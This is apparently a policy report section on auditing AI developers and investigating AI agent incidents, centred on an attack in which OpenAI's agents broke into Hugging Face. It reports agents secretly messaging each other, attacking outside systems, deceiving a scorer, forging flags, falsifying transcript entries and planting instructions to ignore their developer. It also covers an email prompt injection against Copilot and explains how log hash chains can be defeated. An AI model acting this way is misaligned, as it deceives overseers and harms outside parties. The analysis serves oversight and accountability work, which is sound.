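| Question | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | An NTSB investigation |
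| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the examiner? | OpenAI invited them | The board assigns its own staff |
| Who pays? | No fee, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credits | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board, which must find the probable cause |
| What access is guaranteed? | None | Records, premises, tests and testimony, with subpoenas if necessary |
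| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The board |

The credits were a significant exception to METR's rule against payment because they paid for nearly all the analysis. The investigators also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how quickly they could use its model, which it did twice. Using another company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An accident board for AI might avoid this dependence by running its own models on its own computers, at considerable expense.

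The NTSB depends on companies too, but Boeing's engineers worked under the board's direction after the door-plug accident. OpenAI, by contrast, directed the examination of itself, and METR could only have protested or left.

METR published a 91-page report about six weeks after the attack, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026). That is about as fast as the NTSB published its preliminary report on the Washington collision, but nobody has the job of writing a final report on the Hugging Face attack.

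### What official inquiries have obtained

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). An airline would have had that duty from the moment of an accident. OpenAI received the letter about three weeks after the attack and about four weeks after it replaced the first package store.

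Later that month the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. A subpoena does not require the company's consent, but a consumer protection office mainly has to establish whether a company misled or harmed the public, and it may never need to find out why a model behaved as it did.

Congress has obtained less. Two Democratic representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the attack asking whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan later said the company had refused to answer their questions (Fortune, 2026). By then a second case had come to light, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, as EU law requires for serious incidents, but would not say when. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in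 November, which they did.

California has learned the most. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving across the major developers, according to The Decoder. These counts may use different definitions, and no court has tested California's allegations. But if the figure of 80 is roughly right, the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern of the kind that METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate.

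California says it got few documents from OpenAI, even with a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this account is right, METR saw far more of the raw evidence by invitation than California did by legal order. Investigators who can compel evidence still need enough expertise to know what to ask for, and they must be willing to go to court if the company withholds it.

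OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cites the outside investigation as evidence of its openness. The investigation does show some openness, but METR's report cannot show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the agreement put them out of scope.

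California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get evidence, since each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But OpenAI's researchers, who spoke freely to METR in August, will now answer questions with lawyers present.

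## Audits of AI developers in proposals, bills and laws

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI once, after an attack, and OpenAI could have refused. An auditor would examine a developer on a schedule, and a law could require the developer to allow it. Illinois has passed such a law, and members of Congress have introduced a more ambitious bill.

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote. AI developers mostly write their own rules, in documents called safety frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before employees use it, and to restrict any model that scores above a certain level. An auditor could ask for a list of the company's models, check the test results and the decision on each one, and rerun a few tests to see whether the scores match. This would show whether the company had kept its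 promise, but not whether the test was good or the level was low enough. That is harder to judge, and not every scheme requires the auditor to do so.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's confidence depends on how much the company lets it see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit can tell what the auditor might have missed.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
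| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Several systems and some of their inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff | Problems outside the samples, and fraud | $1 million or more |
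| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Everything, including major decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests but takes most of the company's statements on trust. It might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That report could be accurate even if the company were running a more dangerous model internally.

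At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, asks staff how managers really make decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the sampled areas are typical of the rest.

AAL-3 adds an account of the developer's computing power. If a developer has enough chips for ten large training runs and its records account for only eight, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed. Financial auditors similarly find unrecorded bills by starting from the payments instead of the ledger. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

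Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 to convince people who assume the company is cheating, for example when checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The idea of levels comes from accounting, where an examiner may give either limited or reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues also borrow cooling-off periods, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. They say that if the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, much as a financial auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under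 some other industries' standards.

The most useful part of the proposal is its requirement that auditors state what they did not check. However, the levels measure effort and access, and audits at higher levels are only assumed to be more accurate. One way to test this would be to plant known faults in a company's records and see which auditors find them.

### What developers already allow

The most extensive voluntary exercise so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies themselves used those models. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

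Two months later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages without the company's knowledge and attacking Hugging Face. They were taking a test rather than doing ordinary company work, so the situation differed slightly from the one METR had described, but its warning looks well judged. No law required the four companies to respond to it.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that developers have given it access and free use of their models. It ran a second exercise between August and October 2026.

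An assessor that relies on a developer's goodwill can still criticize it bluntly. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. The review is some evidence against the fear that developers can keep assessors quiet by giving them access. But METR's investigators admitted that the same pressure affected their judgment at OpenAI, and other assessors may resist it less.

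### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four others on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day, and it had gone no further by September. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

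The bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It calls such a company a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large frontier developer" took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is an odd choice, because companies will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power as training becomes more efficient.

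Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer was following it. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would report on any significant departures from the framework and on the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor would have to sign the report. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

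To protect its secrets, the developer could make the auditor work on its premises and could restrict copying and even note-taking. Barring auditors from taking a copy of the model's weights is reasonable. But financial auditors must keep working papers so that an inspector can later judge their work, and an AI auditor who may not take notes will have little to show. The bill requires the developer to keep the audit report but doesn't require the auditor to keep anything.

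A company could also make its audit easier by promising less. The bill partly deals with this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. But a developer could meet them with vague promises, and the compliance auditor would have no duty to object if a promise was too weak.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The examination would cover models that a company used only internally as well as those it sold.

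The bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

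Accountants have no comparable test. Suppose an IVO thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident that kills 100 people. The expected loss is 0.1 lives, so a model that speeds up medical research even slightly would pass. If the IVO also sees a one-in-a-million chance of an incident that kills 100 million, the expected loss rises by 100 lives and the model may no longer pass. Nobody can be very confident in an estimate of such a small chance of something that has never happened, so two honest IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree completely. The Under Secretary could narrow the disagreement by writing minimum requirements for assessments, but the estimates would still be guesswork.

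The procedure is much more precise than the standard. An IVO would have to report at least once every six months, on this timetable:

- The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
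- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The first step would reduce the developer's influence over the findings. OpenAI commented on METR's draft four times before anyone else could read the result. Under the bill, officials would have the IVO's version from the start, which would have to describe any important limits on what the IVO could see. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details in the public copy, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed excessive.

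About six weeks passed between the first warning that an OpenAI team had missed and the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole incident could have happened between two six-monthly reports. To cover the gap between reports, the bill requires an IVO to send a new one within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, within 72 hours. Both duties depend on the IVO noticing the problem, which requires continuous monitoring rather than a visit twice a year.

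The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, which under the bill includes the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face would surely have qualified. But the clause doesn't require a different IVO, so the one that approved the company's safeguards could end up judging why they failed. Wirecard's shareholders learned more from KPMG, which had no earlier opinion to defend, than from EY.

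### Losing a licence and avoiding a lawsuit

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods, the qualifications of its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is stricter than in accounting, where an auditor doesn't lose its licence just because accounts it approved turn out to be false. The rule should make IVOs thorough, but it may also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, making it hard for developers to tell which ones matter.

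The threat of revoking a licence will be weak if there are only two or three IVOs, because an Under Secretary who revoked one of three licences might leave several developers with nobody to assess them. The American government has similarly had good reason not to put another giant audit firm out of business since Arthur Andersen collapsed.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill gives IVOs nearly complete immunity. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only for wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury, a company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could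 not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had knowingly lied. The bill sets no fine for such a lie, though the IVO could lose its licence.

Financial auditors also have some protection from lawsuits by investors, but far less. Some investors can sue them over false accounts, and so can the companies they audit.

The case for immunity is that IVOs may be small nonprofits, while a catastrophe under the bill can mean a billion dollars of damage. One lawsuit would bankrupt almost any of them, insurers might refuse to cover them, and competent people might not apply. This is a good argument for limiting damages but a poor one for protecting a reckless IVO. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice, whereas the bill's immunity mostly depends on holding a licence.

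### Illinois requires audits and California does not

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. The annual audits will begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Neither California nor New York requires similar audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

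The Illinois law's audit requirement closely resembles the one in the federal FRONTIER Act, and the two lists of what an audit report must contain are almost identical. But Illinois covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would miss a company that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue. The federal bill would probably cover that company once it had taken in $50 million. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own audit requirements, so if Congress passed it soon, the Illinois audits might never happen.

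Under SB 315, auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a detailed body of written rules, which AI auditing still lacks. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, but it mainly covers the terms between evaluators and companies, such as access, payment and conflicts of interest. Unless someone writes the missing rules by 2028, each Illinois auditor will have to decide what a proper audit is, and developers will be able to choose an auditor whose decision they like.

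California has considered requiring audits of AI developers several times and declined each time. The July 2026 analysis of *SB 813* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the attempts. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but legislators dropped the requirement. The analysis also quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified professionals with settled standards before audits were required.

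The July version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member state commission to write those standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, from medicine to transport. According to BSA, a software industry group, legislators removed the commission and the state standards on August 24 and made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier. BSA still considered the bill premature.

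The weakened bill became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). State officials will decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, but the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

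The industry has a point that standards and trained auditors should come before mandatory audits, since Britain's first audit law let people who knew nothing about bookkeeping serve as auditors. But few people will train as AI auditors or pay to develop standards until audits are required. Illinois's compromise, to pass the law now and start audits in 2028, seems sensible provided someone uses the time to write the rules.

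### The European code and Anthropic's framework

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. This is less than an audit. They can skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests that a public call lasting 20 working days is a sufficient search. A developer that finds nobody can carry on, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty. This exemption is a realistic response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint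 experts to do so.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. According to the California committee's analysis, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and could mention concerns about the company's behaviour during the review. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published. This is better than the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer publishes the report. The framework also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from government money or a shared fund.

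A reasonable argument against licensing evaluators is that a slow or politically motivated official could keep good ones out. But without licences, a developer can hire a lenient evaluator, and the government has no licence to revoke if an evaluator does a bad job.

| Scheme | Status | What the outsider checks | Does the outsider need government approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | No |
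| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but voluntary for developers | Safety risks or compliance with state law | Yes, to qualify as an IVO |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | The riskiest models | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Compliance with the company's own framework, and internal controls | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Whether safeguards are good enough | Yes |

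### The developer still chooses and pays

In all five rows of the table, the developer normally picks its own examiner. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the findings, which rules out the crudest kind of pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe it will lose next year's work if its report is harsh. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. None of these laws and bills requires a different way, despite the evidence from Gujarat that the same auditors report far more honestly when someone other than the audited company assigns them, pays them and checks their work.

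The FRONTIER Act also lacks some of the weaker protections used in finance. Sarbanes-Oxley took the choice of auditor away from managers, but the bill does not specify who within the developer should choose the IVO, so it could be the executive whose models the IVO will judge. The bill also does not limit how long a developer may keep the same IVO or require the developer to explain why it changed to another. The Under Secretary could add such rules, since the bill calls for regulations on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding sources. These rules would be easy to adopt and would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace a strict IVO.

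AI auditors will also have very few possible clients. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one below 15 percent. There may not be many more than seven developers large enough to need an IVO, and one auditor is unlikely to get them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could find clients besides the leading developers.

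### Would competition among verifiers help?

Supporters of IVOs think competition will solve some of these problems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea and sponsored SB 813, says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. Under its approach, the government chooses an outcome, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licensed private bodies compete to find the best way to check for it. Officials would not have to write detailed technical rules that were out of date by the time they took effect. Brundage and colleagues also favour a large pool of auditors, because rivals would try different methods and one auditor's blind spot would matter less.

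These are good reasons to want several verifiers, but they don't show what the verifiers would compete on. Their customers are the developers, who may prefer a quick and friendly assessment to a clever one. Supporters can reply that the licence sets a minimum standard and that a lenient IVO risks losing it. The threat of losing it works only if the Under Secretary finds out which IVOs are lenient. Waiting for a catastrophe is a bad way to find out, and catastrophes may be rare enough for a careless IVO to stay in business for years.

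The FRONTIER Act allows a better approach but doesn't require it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. If officials did this regularly, at random and with a different IVO, a verifier's reputation would depend on being right. Cost would not be a serious objection, because a very large developer would have spent more than $3 billion a year on AI, and even an assessment costing several million dollars would be well under 1 percent of that.

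Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. Many experts who could judge a developer's safeguards own shares in one of the developers or used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would not let anyone with shares in the audited company lead its audit, but would let them do other work on it if they disclosed the shares, because excluding them might leave too few qualified auditors. Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. Auditors could also subcontract specialised work, for example by hiring a security firm to test how well a developer protects its model weights. The FRONTIER Act would allow this as long as the IVO remained responsible for the result.

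The bill's sponsors seem to recognise that the market for IVOs may not develop as they hope. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. The separate deadline for very large developers would not start to run until the Under Secretary had licensed an IVO that could take on a client. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, these developers would undergo only the compliance audit.

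## The records and access an AI investigator would need

An investigator can examine an AI incident only if someone reports it, the evidence survives, and the company hands over that evidence. Existing AI laws deal mostly with reporting and much less with keeping evidence. American law has no procedure designed for examining a model after an incident.

### Which incidents developers must report

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems doing. How soon they get it depends on four sets of rules. One, California's SB 53, is already in force. Another, New York's RAISE Act, is a similar law covering the largest developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

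| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in an emergency |
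| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| OpenAI's pledge | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

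California's triggers for incident reporting are narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same is true of the theft of a model's weights. A developer whose model was stolen would not have to report the theft under that clause until someone was hurt, when it might be too late to warn anyone.

Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face either, so only the clause on deception could have covered it. The agents were trying to fool what they thought was an automated scorer, in a test of hacking rather than honesty. This could reasonably count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could reply that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Airlines rarely have to make this kind of judgment, because the NTSB lists the events they must report.

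The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it: two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fortune mistakenly attributes these deadlines to Article 55.

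These categories still leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit neatly under either a security breach or serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. According to Fortune, no US law required OpenAI to disclose it.

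Narrow definitions can also affect what a company investigates for itself. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments may draw on sources such as investigations of "serious incidents" (the European term) and "critical safety incidents" (the Californian term). An event that meets neither definition may get less attention.

None of these laws requires developers to report near misses as such. The EU code asks for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub that would also cover hazards, such as a laboratory discovering before release that its model had a dangerous new capability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run the hub because the institute does not punish anyone, which is much the same reason that NASA collects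 pilots' reports. They estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

The hub would have trouble copying NASA's success. Pilots file reports partly because doing so can protect their licences, whereas Croxton and colleagues would reward companies with goodwill and better access to the data. The hub would also find it harder to keep reports anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so an expert could often guess which developer a report came from.

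The laws cover incidents inside a developer unevenly. SB 53's triggers can also apply to unreleased models, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU AI Act mostly regulates models on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a developer in a similar case could argue that the Act did not apply.

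OpenAI has promised more on this point than any of these laws require. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on September 16, 2026, covers bad behaviour during training and testing, whether or not it harmed anyone. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one case in which an unreleased model inserted instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

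Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety staff then decide whether it is ready to disclose, which means publishing it within six business days, or needs a minor investigation, which allows 12 business days. Complex cases involving other companies will usually take longer, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face could be among the slowest to become public. Staff who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal only to OpenAI's senior leaders. The deadlines also do little for incidents that nobody notices, and the earliest of the six cases dated from the previous October.

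Short deadlines can lead to premature explanations, as Anthropic discovered in July. It announced that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during three security tests, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. A first report should therefore give only the facts, as an airline's does, and leave the explanation for later.

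### What would serve as a flight recorder

The evidence an investigator of an AI incident would need is spread across the developer's computers, and different teams often control different parts of it.

| Record | What it could show | What its loss would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts with the raw chain of thought | What the agent saw, did and gave as its reasons | Knowing why it seemed to act |
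| Tool and network logs | Which commands ran and which outside computers they reached | Checking whether the transcript is accurate |
| The exact weights, and earlier checkpoints | How the same model behaves when someone changes the situation, and when the behaviour first appeared | Any experiment on the model involved |
| Training data, training tasks and reward settings | What behaviour the developer rewarded, perhaps by accident | Tracing the behaviour to its origin |
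| Test settings and safeguards | What the agent could reach and which alarms were on | Rebuilding the incident |
| Staff messages and approvals | Who knew what, and when | Explaining why people did not stop it |

Transcripts need to include everything the agent read and wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which security testers hid malicious instructions in an email. Once the agent read the email, the testers could extract sensitive information without the user knowing. A record of only the agent's actions would have shown the leak but not who caused it.

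When an agent's working text grows too long during a long task, the system replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from that. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's answers about whether it might be causing real harm changed abruptly after such a summary. The OpenAI model that planted instructions for itself put them in such summaries. An investigator who had the full history but not the summaries could misjudge what text the model could see at a given moment.

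An investigator cannot reliably recreate a lost transcript by running the model again. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so a second run from the same starting point may diverge within a few steps. Investigators therefore need the transcript to establish what the model did, even if they have the weights and can test how it tends to behave.

Retraining is a more subtle way to lose evidence. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour will naturally want to train it away at once, which produces new weights. If it doesn't keep the old ones, investigators can't examine the model that behaved dangerously, only its retrained replacement. The old weights are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Training data and frequent checkpoints take far more room, but a developer can keep only those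 from the relevant stage of training.

Staff messages may matter more than any of the technical records. OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and an investigator could not learn from agent transcripts why people did not act on them.

### How long developers must keep the evidence

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But these rules cover only particular uses of AI, so they usually wouldn't apply to an agent running on a developer's own test computers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a description of how they trained the model, but this documentation isn't a record of what the model did during an incident.

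Signatories of the EU code must keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years. In California, a developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither rule requires a developer to save the model weights or logs involved in an incident that nobody has recognised yet.

American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Its lawyers normally issue a "legal hold", an instruction to stop deleting relevant records, and OpenAI's staff policy treats failing to keep records under a hold as misconduct. This protection is useful but may come too late, because engineers can rebuild a broken system within hours, before a lawyer has heard of the problem.

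A rule modelled on aviation would require the developer to preserve evidence as soon as an incident occurs, without waiting for a request. The developer would have to switch off automatic deletion, copy the contents of affected computers before cleaning them, and keep the weights of every model involved. It could still shut down a dangerous agent immediately, as rescuers may move wreckage to free a survivor. Like an airline, it would have to name the people on duty responsible for preserving the evidence.

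Even this rule would fail if the developer noticed the incident too late. Anthropic's fourth break-in took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A system that deleted logs after six months would already have destroyed the evidence. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no other case as serious. The search is good evidence that a large developer can keep its internal records for longer than six months.

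### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

A complete log is of little use if the agent can edit it. METR describes how agents at OpenAI altered parts of some transcripts by making one command appear in the record while a different one ran. A developer can guard against this by recording the same action in several places, so that a false entry in one log would conflict with the others. The server that runs the model can store the command the model wrote, the computer that receives the command can store what it executed, and the network equipment can store any outside connection.

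The agent must not have access to the system that stores these logs. The administrators of the computers it works on should not have access either, because an agent may steal their passwords. The logging system should allow new entries but prevent anyone from changing or deleting old ones. It also needs accurate clocks, since METR had to reconstruct many of the times in its account of the Hugging Face attack.

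An investigator can also check the developer's records against the victim's logs. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's analysis of its systems identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI's agents would have had to tamper with both companies' records to hide those actions.

A hash chain makes later tampering easier to detect. A hash function is a formula that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

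*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ)

Here *m*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. For example, a log might record how many files an agent uploads each hour. A toy hash function could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new number and keep the last two digits. The starting fingerprint is 50.

| Hour | Files uploaded | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 40 to 0 |
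| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 50 + 12 = 362 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 × 62 + 40 = 474 | 74 | 34 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 × 74 + 5 = 523 | 23 | 43 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 × 23 + 8 = 169 | 69 | 09 |

If an agent changes the 40 to 0 and leaves the fingerprints alone, anyone who repeats the calculation for the second hour gets 34 instead of 74. A cleverer agent would recalculate every fingerprint from there on. The log would then be consistent, but its final fingerprint would be 09. Someone outside the company who had received the original final fingerprint, 69, would know the log had changed. A developer could send its latest fingerprint to a regulator every few minutes, and with a proper hash function this would reveal practically nothing about the contents.

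The toy function is easy to get around. After changing the 40 to 0, the agent could change the third entry from 5 to 85. Since 7 × 34 + 85 = 323, the third fingerprint would be 23 again and the fourth would still be 69. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry that produces the same fingerprint.

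Some systems also mix a secret key into the calculation, so that only someone with the key can produce a valid fingerprint. This offers no protection if agents can find or guess the key. The flags in ExploitGym worked this way, and METR found that the agents could forge them because the default starting value gave the right answer.

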